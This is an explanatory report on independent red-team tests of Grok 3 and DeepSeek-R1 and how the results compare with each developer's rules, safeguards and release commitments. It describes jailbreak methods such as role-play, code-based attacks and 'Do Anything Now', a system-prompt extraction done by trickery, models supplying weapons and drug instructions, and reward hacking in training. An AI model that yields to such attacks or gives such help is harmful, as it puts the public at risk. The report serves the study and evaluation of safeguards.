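# Independent safety tests of Grok and DeepSeek models compared with their developers' stated rules

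## The two developers and how refusal is tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write instructions for committing crimes. Most developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, and most publish rules about refusals. Academics, security companies, government institutes and occasionally individual users then test the models independently. Their results do not always match the developers' rules. Much-discussed examples from early 2025 involved Grok, from the American company xAI, and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

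### xAI and DeepSeek

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted an AI that would be "truth seeking" and have a "rebellious streak". His rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI that July, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*.

xAI launched Grok 3 in a livestream on February 17, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Grok 3 was a closed model, meaning that xAI did not release its weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) offered the model only through the social network X and the site Grok.com, with access for programmers to follow in the coming weeks. It also described Grok 3 as still in training and promised frequent updates, so tests run two weeks apart may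 have used different versions. Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* reported that Musk promised in August 2025 to release the weights within six months, and TechBriefly (2026) reported that he repeated the promise the following February.

DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou. Its R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Reasoning Revealed* noted that users of an early preview could read those steps, whereas OpenAI hid the steps of its comparable model, o1. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 with open weights on January 20, so anyone could download the files and run, alter or sell the model under the permissive MIT License. The same day, DeepSeek opened the website and programming interface and released six smaller models "distilled" from R1, meaning trained to imitate it. "R1" in a test report can therefore mean DeepSeek's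 hosted service, the full model on someone else's computers, or one of the smaller models.

Critical reports followed within weeks of each release. Press articles collected in OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* described Grok 3 giving detailed instructions for making chemical weapons and xAI adding safeguards afterwards. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania wrote that R1 answered every harmful request they gave it using an automated jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. xAI had advertised a less restricted assistant, whereas DeepSeek's models tightly controlled political content but still helped with serious harm.

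### From requests to a rate

This kind of probing is known in computer security as red teaming, which Goldman (2025), in *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, describes as stress-testing a model by simulating attacks. A refusal test is a form of red teaming that measures how often a model answers harmful requests. The tester chooses a list of these requests, sends them to the model, has a grader label each reply, and calculates the share the model answered.

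Many testers take their list of harmful requests from a published benchmark. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides 510 harmful behaviors, from cybercrime and chemical weapons to copying copyrighted text, and a standard procedure for attacking models and scoring their replies. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces StrongREJECT, which pairs 313 forbidden prompts with a grader that scores how useful a reply would be to a wrongdoer. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) covers agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and web search, with 110 handwritten, openly malicious multi-step tasks (440 with variants).

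Choosing the requests takes judgment, because a model can "fail" on an item without doing anything its developer objects to. Mazeika and colleagues left out tasks such as writing encryption functions, which both ransomware and ordinary security software need, because developers would be unlikely to want a refusal there. Souly and colleagues found that an older list asked about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many parts of the world, and GPT-4 answered that question without a jailbreak. No list is complete, either. Goldman quotes Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the hacker conference Def Con, as saying that stress tests will always miss "unknown unknowns".

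The tester can send a request plainly or inside a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are fixed templates that fit around any request. Others use a second model to keep rewording the request based on the tested model's replies. The share of plain requests that the tested model answers is called the compliance rate. For requests sent with a jailbreak, that share is usually called the attack success rate.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the grader. The simplest grader is a word search, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applied several graders to an attack that translates requests into little-used languages. The attack's success rate was 96.0% under the word search but 2.7% when a language model graded the replies using the StrongREJECT criteria. When the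 researchers read the final replies from one of their three target models, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

StrongREJECT avoids this by giving each reply a score,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A reply that neither refuses nor helps scores zero. The HarmBench grader works to a different standard: it counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if, say, the resulting code is wrong, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. Both graders come close to human judgment on average. When Souly and colleagues compared them with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, each overshot by about 0.01, and the word search by 0.48.

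Rejection rates alone can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be safe. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sorts replies into unsafe, rejected and safe, and defines a safe reply as one that engages with the subject and warns the user about the risks. On DeepSeek's questions, OpenAI's o1 rejected 50.4% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 3.6%, yet their unsafe rates were close, at 9.0% and 10.7%.

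### One model with two rates

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, once each and with no jailbreak, and the model answers 5. The compliance rate is 5%. The tester then sends the same requests using a jailbreak, allows ten attempts at each, and counts a request as answered if any attempt works. This time the model answers 90, so the attack success rate is 90%.

The model has learned to refuse harmful requests, but its refusals are brittle. It answers 5% of the requests when a user asks plainly and gives up after a refusal, and 90% when a user has a jailbreak and keeps trying. If the 5 requests it answers when asked plainly are among the 90, then there are 85 that it refuses when asked plainly but answers when they are disguised.

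Much of the success here comes from repeated attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.21 and *K* = 10, that is about 0.9, so a jailbreak that works only 21% of the time could still produce the 90% in the example. Real attempts are seldom independent, and some requests are harder than others, but more attempts still raise the chance of at least one success. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered requests to a small version of Meta's older model Llama 2. It answered none of them when asked once each. They then sent each request a hundred times, and the grader using the StrongREJECT criteria found a harmful answer for half of them.

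Real gaps can be as wide as the invented one. In the 2024 HarmBench results, GPT-4 Turbo complied with 7.0% of the standard text requests when Mazeika and colleagues sent them plainly and 81.9% under one automated attack. Under a collection of human-written jailbreaks, it complied with 1.5%, less than for plain requests. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attack, so a headline that names only the model is incomplete.

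### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from the model's training, its system prompt or a filter, and the person reading the reply often cannot tell which.

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, or by rewarding it for declining. This changes the model's weights, so every copy of the files has the same tendency to refuse. Further training can strengthen that tendency. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) retrained models of the R1 family to refuse more. In one of its examples, an R1-type model answered a question about how people are executed with a survey of historical and current methods, while the retrained version declined. An encyclopedia would also answer that question, so not every added refusal is an improvement. Training can also remove the tendency to refuse. Souly and colleagues ran their experiments on Dolphin, a version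 of an open model that somebody had trained specifically to remove its safety training.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer, or whoever deploys the model, places before the user's conversation. It can be written and changed quickly. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a short instruction to refuse harmful tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 82.6% of their malicious tasks, up from 48.9%. Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, refused 32.7%, up from 1.1%, but with a jailbreak template it refused none, with or without the instruction.

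A filter is separate software that screens requests or replies and can block them regardless of what the model writes. DeepSeek calls its filter the risk control system. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it checks each user message against a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the exchange to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a set of written safety standards, and the service can withdraw a reply that fails them. DeepSeek also tested V3's own replies with and without the filter. The filter cut unsafe replies from 17.6% to 5.3% on plain requests and from 36.4% to 2.3% under jailbreaks. As filters usually do, it also raised rejections of the plain requests, from 8.1% to 25.4%.

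Someone who downloads open weights gets the trained model but not the developer's system prompt or filter, which stay on the developer's servers. The new operator may add others or none. A test of downloaded weights therefore shows what anyone with enough computing power can obtain, while a test of the app shows what an ordinary user can obtain. In discussing DeepSeek's own models, *DeepSeek-R1* warns that open models face more severe jailbreak problems because local copies lack a risk control system, and it advises others who deploy R1 to build one.

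Closed models raise the opposite difficulty, since outsiders cannot test them without their filters. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the programming interfaces for Claude and Google's Gemini came with filters that testers could not remove, so the strength of the underlying models was not measured. The same problem affects comparisons between companies. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) counted ten times as many unsafe replies from R1 as from OpenAI's o3-mini, but the researchers suspected that a feature in OpenAI's service that catches policy violations accounted for an important part of the difference. To that extent, they had compared R1 alone with o3-mini plus a filter. Grok 3 was available only inside xAI's products at launch, so early testers could examine the model only together with any filters around it.

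### Three kinds of stated rule

Developers publish rules of different kinds, and a test result bears on each of them differently.

Terms of use restrict what customers may do with a service, and a company can close the account of someone who breaks them. If a user asks for help with a fraud and the model gives it, the user has broken the terms, but the terms may not cover whether the model should have refused. They also don't necessarily apply to people who run downloaded copies of the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which doesn't limit the purposes for which people use the model.

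A behavior policy governs a model's replies. xAI's basic refusal policy is one example, and it says Grok should decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. Another example is the set of safety standards that DeepSeek's filter applies, which rule out advice on illegal activities, among much else. These standards apply only to replies in the hosted service, and a downloaded copy of R1 runs without them.

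A release limit is a condition the developer sets for itself, typically a figure a model must meet on a named test before the public can use it. Of the three, only a release limit defines in advance what result would count as failure. xAI later adopted one.

The model in the invented example answered 5% of plain requests and 90% of disguised ones. Neither rate breaches any terms of use, because those terms bind users. Under a policy like xAI's, the 5 plain requests it answered count as failures if they showed clear criminal intent. Whether the disguised ones count is debatable, because the disguise is often meant to hide that intent. A 10% release limit would allow the model's release if the test used plain requests and block it if the test used jailbreaks.

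Both benchmarks draw on companies' usage policies, but neither uses a text by xAI or DeepSeek. Mazeika and colleagues based the HarmBench behaviors on a summary of the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Souly and colleagues took their categories, which include disinformation and sexual content as well as violence and crime, from the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the hosting company DeepInfra. A high score on either benchmark shows that a model gives help that several large companies forbid their users to seek. To tell whether the model also broke its own developer's rules, one has to check those rules separately.

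## Four explanations of why the models complied

A high compliance rate doesn't show why a model broke a rule, even when the rule clearly covers the request. The developer may never have cared about the rule, may have cared but never checked whether the model followed it, or may have lacked the time and money to train the model to refuse reliably. It may also be that nearly every model fails the test. Critics and defenders of Grok and DeepSeek have argued for all of these explanations, sometimes for two at once, and each leads to different expectations about how the models behave elsewhere.

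### Priorities

On this view, what a model refuses depends more on what its developer's leaders value than on the company's written rules, because refusal training takes staff and attention, and the leaders decide where those go.

xAI has supplied the view with plenty of material. A week after Grok 3's launch, Fortune (2025) noted that Grok had fewer guardrails than some competitors, which Musk said made it a "maximally truth-seeking AI". It also had an "Unhinged Mode" for deliberately offensive replies. The bluntest statement came a year later from a former employee, who told The Verge anonymously that Musk wanted the model more unhinged "because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him", as Futurism reported. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, quotes Musk's answer: "everyone's job is safety" at xAI, and a separate safety department would be a fake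 one that exists to calm outsiders. So Musk rejects the charge of not valuing safety. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, made a similar charge in court in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI failed to prioritize safety while developing Grok and fired him for raising concerns. These are accusations from people who have left the company, one of whom is suing it.

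A company can want an irreverent assistant without wanting one that explains how to make weapons. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, which reports tests from July 2025, does not object to pornography or politically incorrect opinions, but says that help with nerve agents goes far beyond any reasonable meaning of "unfiltered". To explain the weapons answers, the priorities view must also assume that a company that regards refusals as censorship does little refusal training of any kind, and so neglects serious cases along with trivial ones. That is plausible, but Musk's remarks about truth-seeking don't establish it.

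In DeepSeek's case, the priority comes largely from the state. A Chinese company must file its chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before a public launch. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) argues that "AI safety" in this system puts political security first. In *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, likewise says that regulating political content has always been the Communist Party's "top priority", but that some people in the system care deeply about other harms, especially to children. Woo also reports that Chinese chatbots are safer than American ones by some measures, with less violence and pornography, so their developers can't be training only for political conformity.

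A draft national standard from May 2024 shows how the state's priority could reach a model. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that developers had to compile questions their model should refuse and show that it refused more than 95% of them. Those questions covered only political content and discrimination. An earlier technical document had told developers to watch for models that could help create biological or chemical weapons, but the draft dropped that passage. Its question tests also didn't include jailbreak attempts. A company preparing for these tests would train its model heavily on topics like Tiananmen Square, and could pass the refusal part without checking what the model says about nerve agents. However, the draft wasn't legally binding, and the authorities also ran their own tests before approving a model, so it covers only some of the requirements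 a company had to meet.

### Rules without enforcement

Both developers' written rules forbade harmful use. DeepSeek had also signed an industry pledge on AI safety in December 2024, a month before it released R1, and China Media Project notes that the pledge mentioned red teaming. According to the enforcement view, readers can learn little about a model from such rules and pledges unless the company trains it to follow them, tests whether it does, and holds back a model that fails.

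Zach Stein-Perlman made this case against xAI in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, which criticizes the Risk Management Framework that xAI published in August 2025. The framework sets out xAI's safeguards and its conditions for releasing a model. xAI had circulated a draft six months earlier, which Stein-Perlman says the company never implemented. xAI acknowledged that Grok 4 had enough knowledge of biology and chemistry to be dangerous, and the company relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. But it reported no red teaming of those safeguards, which Stein-Perlman says "seem to be meaningless in practice".

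About a week after xAI claimed to have safeguards in place, Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still answered an openly worded request about a nerve agent. A week later, it refused. This is one question tried by one person, but it fits the enforcement view, because the refusal came with new filtering or instructions, some time after the rules were written. Stein-Perlman could not reconcile the earlier answer with the near-zero answer rates that xAI had published, and suspected that xAI had tested only questions from users who said they meant harm.

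Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, had complained the month before that xAI released Grok 4 without any safety report. Fortune (2025) quotes Marks calling this "reckless" and questioning which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had also been late with such reports, but said they had at least tested their models and documented the findings. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say xAI had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, as Futurism reported. Hendrycks may well have been right, but the enforcement view concerns whether a bad result would have delayed the release, and tests that outsiders can't read give no evidence that it would have.

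The same complaint applies to DeepSeek. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* says that Chinese companies neither test new frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them nor follow published safety policies. Pelrine later found, in *Security Stress Test*, that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. A company that routinely tested its models against known attacks would probably have caught this.

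The enforcement view identifies a missing step but does not explain why it is missing. A company can leave a rule unenforced because its leaders dislike it or because nobody has time to carry it out. This view is therefore compatible with both the priorities view and the resources view. It adds the claim that publishing a rule changes nothing until someone acts on it.

### Cheap or hurried development, and open release

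Cisco offered the best-known explanation of R1's failures, that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The researchers cited a reported training cost of about $6 million, compared with the billions spent by companies like OpenAI. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* gives $294,000, a figure from DeepSeek's own paper. The two figures probably cover different costs, since DeepSeek built R1 on top of its existing V3 model.

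Cisco's sentence could mean that the training methods weakened the model's refusals, or that DeepSeek saved money by doing little safety work. DJ Sampath, a vice president at Cisco, leaned towards the second reading. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes him as saying that R1 might have been cheaper to build but that "the investment has perhaps not gone into" deciding what safety the model needed. One reader of Cisco's post objected to the word "compromised" for a similar reason, suggesting that DeepSeek had simply put little or no emphasis on safety. Cisco's test can't show which reading is right, because it measured only the finished model.

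DeepSeek's own account is evidence against the claim that it put "no emphasis" on safety. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained a safety reward model, a program that scores replies during training, on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It trained a similar model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek used scores from the two models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to "reward hacking", in which a model learns to get higher scores without giving better answers. So DeepSeek did train R1 for safety, and it kept this part of the training short at least partly for a technical reason rather than to save money.

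For xAI the scarce resource would have to be time or staff. Fortune (2025) wrote that Musk, eager to catch up with OpenAI and then overtake it, had "prioritized speed over safety". It quoted xAI's Jimmy Ba saying at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 that a year earlier the company didn't even have Grok 2. Stein-Perlman adds that xAI had only a few safety staff. In *Researchers Find Elon Musk’s New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking*, Tangermann interviewed Alex Polyakov, chief executive of the security company Adversa AI, who blamed haste for the weaknesses of both developers' models and said the new releases were "racing for speed over security". Choosing speed is itself a priority, but the resources view, unlike the priorities view, supposes that the company would have liked the refusals and would have trained them properly given more time.

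How a model is released matters separately from cost. Security Boulevard reports that DeepSeek itself found R1 "relatively unsafe" without its filter, and CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* adds that users can also alter the model's safety mechanisms. If this accounts for the results, political refusals should also weaken in downloaded copies. To some extent they do, since Woo reports that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. But the form of release can't explain Grok 3's results, because xAI kept that model's weights closed.

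### Tests that most models fail

Polyakov also told Wired that any model can be broken and "it's just a matter of how much effort you put in", as Futurism reported. If so, a successful attack reveals little about the developer, which is at odds with the complaint about haste. Futurism notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1 in the same comparison, with an attack success rate of 96%. That supports the title of Techzine's *DeepSeek is unsafe and it's got nothing to do with China*. Image safeguards fail in the same way. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that researchers at the company Mindgard had got graphic images out of Grok using a jailbreak that had already worked on ChatGPT.

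Yet OpenAI's o1-preview complied only 26% of the time in the comparison that Llama and R1 failed, so the test did distinguish between models. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that every frontier model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, but that the time needed varies widely. Breaking the safeguards on biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within half a year. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies credits the improvement to engineering investment. These findings confirm the testing view's premise that all models break, but undercut its conclusion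 that the developer's choices hardly matter.

All models break under attack, but that doesn't excuse a model that complies without being attacked. The July 2025 tester wrote of Grok 4, "This isn't a jailbreak situation". That was nearly right. The tester avoided role-play, elaborate disguises and gradual escalation, but did attach thin educational excuses to several requests.

Someone who accepts that models differ can still doubt that the differences matter. In the comments under the tester's post, one reader asked people not to confuse "brand safety" with the causes of existential risk, the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. The reader argued that this risk depends mostly on how capable a system is and hardly at all on whether it says ugly things. Another commenter agreed that capability matters more, but thought that a model which explains how to make a nerve agent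 shows negligence inside xAI. The first replied that a company can't be negligent by omitting something that has no meaningful effect on the risk, and called refusing such requests "safety theater".

A third commenter later based a reply on xAI's own position, which by then was that safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, kept Grok 4 from helping with biological and chemical weapons. The commenter argued that if those safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at a basic safety measure it had itself attempted, and either didn't understand this or was lying about it. The commenter would have thought better of xAI's prospects on safety if it had openly called its safeguards theater, but it had said the opposite. This reply seems right about negligence, because a company that tells the public a safeguard is necessary can't defend a broken one by saying it was never needed.

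It leaves open whether refusals protect anyone. The tester gave the example of a suicidal user who gets instructions with no effort, and argued that even imperfect resistance makes them somewhat harder to get. The first commenter doubted that those particular instructions would seriously harm anyone and preferred a model that answers straightforwardly. A person in crisis may act on the first answer without looking for another, so extinction is the wrong standard here. The doubt is more convincing when the user is a determined wrongdoer. Stein-Perlman, a critic of xAI's framework, considers misuse through a hosted service a relatively small problem, partly because wrongdoers can turn to open-weight or poorly guarded models instead. By that reasoning, the release of R1 made Grok's refusals less valuable.

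"Safety theater" is a judgment about what refusals are worth. It explains Grok's answers only if xAI shared that judgment and trained Grok accordingly, in which case it is the same as the priorities view.

### What each view predicts

The table gives what one would expect to find if each view were the whole story.

| View | Plain harmful requests | Attacked requests | Political questions | After a rule changes |
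|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | The model answers, unless its developer cares about that harm | Refusals hold best on subjects the developer cares about | DeepSeek's models refuse; Grok answers | Little changes unless the priorities change too |
| Rules without enforcement | The model often answers, even where a rule forbids it | Most attacks succeed | The model refuses only where somebody checks | Nothing changes until training, instructions, filters or release decisions do |
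| Resources and release form | Basic training produces some refusals | Most attacks succeed, most easily on downloaded weights | The hosted service refuses more than a downloaded copy | The hosted service can change quickly, a new model more slowly, and existing downloads not at all |
| The tests | The model mostly refuses, as its rivals do | Most attacks succeed, as they do on rivals | Attacks get past these refusals too | Scores depend more on the attack than on the rule |

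Requests that include an attack are the most common evidence but the least useful for distinguishing the four explanations, because the attacks would be expected to succeed under three of them. Other evidence can distinguish the explanations, depending on the answers to five questions.

- Did a rule cover the model's reply, or only the user's conduct? If only the user's, there was nothing for the developer to enforce on the model.

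- Was the request plain? The testing view accounts well for elaborate attacks that work on everyone's models. It has no account of open requests that Grok or R1 answered and rival models refused.

- Which layer did the tester reach? Fortune (2025) ran a small distilled version of R1 on a laptop, and it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre that DeepSeek's online service refused. Anyone who sets the online service's political refusals beside harmful answers from a downloaded copy is comparing two different systems.

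- Could the developer obtain refusals when it wanted them? If a model reliably refuses political questions but not requests for serious harm, in the same layer and under the same pressure, a general lack of money or skill is a poor explanation, and the priorities view gains.

- Did behavior change with the rule? A model that refuses more as soon as its developer publishes a new text, with no other change, would count against the enforcement view. If the refusals arrive only with a new system prompt or filter, that favors it. If they arrive after a public scandal, while the text stays as it was, the developer's priorities probably moved first.

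## What xAI's rules asked of Grok 3 and what testers obtained

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it had published rules for Grok's users and a draft framework for future versions, but no rules on what Grok 3 itself should refuse. Testers soon got the model to explain how to commit serious crimes, though it is hard to find a published rule that those replies broke.

### The promise of fewer restrictions

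xAI had advertised Grok from the beginning as a chatbot that refused less than its rivals. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". xAI added in the same announcement that it would work towards "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use". The two promises are compatible, but they leave a wide space between them. Somebody who wants to build a single bomb, make an illegal drug or hide a body is asking for something worse than spicy and less than catastrophic, and the announcement gave no hint of whether Grok should help.

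Musk's remarks at the launch of Grok 3 were about opinions. The Star's *Musk launches ‘scary smart’ AI chatbot* (2025) quotes him as saying that xAI wanted the truth even when it was "at odds with what is politically correct". Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) likewise reported that the presenters wanted a chatbot that didn't need to be politically correct. Musk also called the model "kind of a beta" with "some imperfections", and advised anyone who wanted something more polished to wait a week.

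Two days later, xAI published a long written announcement with scores in mathematics, science and programming, but no results on harmful requests. The company said it was keen to improve "adversarial robustness", meaning resistance to attack, as it continued training the model. Zvi wrote in *Grok Grok* that "on safety we are totally in the dark" and complained that xAI had released no model card, the document in which a developer usually reports a model's tests and limitations.

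### Rules for Grok's users

The rules in force governed customers. In its Acceptable Use Policy, effective January 2, 2025, xAI (2025) told users that they were "free to use our Service as you see fit" if they obeyed the law, harmed nobody and respected its guardrails. It forbade them to use Grok to develop chemical or biological weapons, to hack or defraud people, or to "critically harm" human life. xAI did not describe the guardrails, so the policy does not show which requests Grok would decline.

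xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2025), effective three days before the launch, shifted responsibility further towards users by making them responsible for "Content", which included both their prompts and Grok's replies. Under these terms, a user who asked Grok for a bomb recipe was responsible for the recipe it supplied. The terms also included a warning that Grok might reply with coarse language, sexual situations or violence, "depending on how you choose to interact" with it. They did not cover the version of Grok inside X, one of the two places where xAI offered Grok 3, because X's own terms applied there.

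Like other terms of use, these texts bound the customer and left open what Grok itself should refuse.

### What xAI agreed to in Seoul

xAI had also accepted duties of its own. In May 2024 it and 15 other organizations agreed to a set of voluntary promises about their most capable models, which appeared as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the copy kept by AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, the signatories promised to assess the risks of a model before they deployed it, including how well its safeguards worked against foreseeable misuse. They would have people inside and outside the company red-team it for severe threats. They would also set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and in the extreme case would not deploy a model that they couldn't keep below them. Each would publish a safety framework by the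 next AI summit, in France.

These commitments applied to Grok 3 because they cover models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and xAI was advertising Grok 3 as such a model. However, they concern the company's conduct, and none of them lists requests that a model must refuse. A signatory could keep them all and still release a chatbot that explains how to make drugs, if it had decided that drugs were not a severe risk.

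It is unclear whether xAI kept its promise to assess Grok 3 before the launch, because it may have run tests without publishing the results. The signatories had also promised public transparency about how they carried out the commitments, except for dangerous and commercially sensitive details. xAI's launch announcement contained no safety results, which is hard to reconcile with that second promise.

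### The draft framework of February 2025

xAI published a draft Risk Management Framework on February 10, 2025, the day the French summit opened, and so met the Seoul deadline. The draft contains the nearest thing to a refusal rule that xAI had at the time. The company wrote that it trains Grok to "robustly refuse" requests for help with "highly injurious malicious use".

The draft's definition of "Grok" excludes Grok 3, even though the sentence about refusals sounds like a description of the Grok that anyone could use. xAI expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", and for simplicity it called all those future systems "Grok". Grok 3 was already in development on February 10, since xAI launched it a week later and described it even then as still in training. Taken literally, the sentence about refusals says how xAI trains systems that nobody had started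 to develop, though xAI may simply have drafted it carelessly.

Under the draft, future Grok models would have applied "heightened safeguards" to requests that carried a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of large-scale violence, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. xAI's examples included a request for step-by-step instructions for mass violence. The company was particularly concerned about events that would kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It said it "may potentially" use safeguards such as refusal training, filters, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the patterns inside a model that lead to a dangerous reply. These safeguards did not cover ordinary murder, fraud or drug-making, so the draft did little to fill the gap xAI had left in 2023.

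The draft also lacked pass marks. xAI listed several tests of hazardous knowledge and gave the limit for each as "X%", followed by an example. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the example was 65%, whereas GPT-4 had scored 82.2%. xAI would count its safeguards as adequate only if Grok scored within the limit, presumably because a well-guarded model would decline many of the questions. Suppose a model knows 85% of the answers, refuses a share *r* of the questions at random, and gets no credit for a refusal. Its score is then

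0.85 × (1 − *r*),

which falls to 65% when *r* is about 0.24. Such a model could pass while answering three-quarters of the questions. The example for a harder test of practical virology was stricter, at 15%, which is below the 22.1% that expert virologists average. But these are exam questions, and a model's score on them doesn't reveal whether it would help a user who openly announces a crime.

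The Seoul signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but xAI wrote its threshold as "X%", which makes that assessment impossible. xAI also said it might release a model that did badly on a particular test if the expected benefits outweighed the risks. It planned to publish an updated version within three months but did not issue the finished framework until August (xAI, 2025).

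On February 20, three days after the launch, xAI published a second version of the draft, nearly identical except for one addition. Both versions let Grok answer dangerous requests from vetted users, such as outside safety auditors. The second also let it answer anyone whose request covered "information that is already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". xAI gave no reason for the change, but it can't have been a response to the first widely read report that Grok 3 had explained how to make chemical weapons, which came later.

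### What testers obtained

Adversa AI's *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming* was the earliest published test, appearing the day after the launch. Around the following weekend, Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur and self-described "AI evangelist", began posting on X about chemical weapons. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* and other articles covered his posts. Holistic AI's *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* followed on February 25, 2025.

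| Tester | Date in 2025 | Product | Number of requests | Plain or attacked | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversa AI | February 18 | Grok 3, mode unknown | Unknown | Attacked, with jailbreaks of three kinds | Unknown | Success with every kind of jailbreak and every subject |
| Linus Ekenstam | About February 23 | Grok 3, mode unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ekenstam himself | Long instructions for chemical weapons, with suppliers |
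| Holistic AI | February 25 | Grok 3 in "Think" mode | 37 | Attacked, with known jailbreaks | A language model, then human reviewers | 36 unsafe replies |

Adversa AI called its own trial "very simple". Its testers began with a role-play jailbreak that was already in circulation, and it worked. They then used jailbreaks that exploit a model's ability to process code, and others that exploit the way it processes fragments of text. Grok 3 explained how to make a bomb, extract an illegal drug and dispose of a body. The write-up refers to "every" jailbreak without giving a count, so the word might mean five or fifty. The only plain request it describes was for Grok 3's system prompt, which the model declined to reveal until the testers used tricks. Adversa AI did not report the result of a plain request for bomb-making instructions.

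Grok had given instructions for making explosives before Grok 3 was released. Inquirer's *Study reveals Grok chatbot will detail how to make drugs* reported that Adversa AI had tested six popular chatbots and got bomb instructions from Grok "with little manipulation". The Daily Dot's *‘Turn it off’* reported that in January 2025, a month before Grok 3 launched, X users showed Grok explaining how to make explosives at home and linking to the ingredients on Amazon. Because Grok already had this weakness, a rushed launch in February can't fully explain it.

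Holistic AI's audit is the only one of the three for which the total number of prompts is known. Its 37 prompts included well-known jailbreaks, such as "Do Anything Now", that tell the model to play a character without restrictions. The testers ran Grok 3 in Think mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers, to compare it with other reasoning models. Grok 3 gave 36 unsafe replies, an attack success rate of 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 gave 25 and OpenAI's o1 gave none.

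The 37 prompts were not a random sample of known jailbreaks, and prompts built on the same idea tend to succeed or fail together. A 95% confidence interval that ignores both problems puts the jailbreak success rate against Grok 3 between about 86% and nearly 100%. o1 blocked all 37 prompts, so it was possible to defend against them, though a filter in OpenAI's service may have blocked some of them. xAI could have tried such well-known jailbreaks before the launch.

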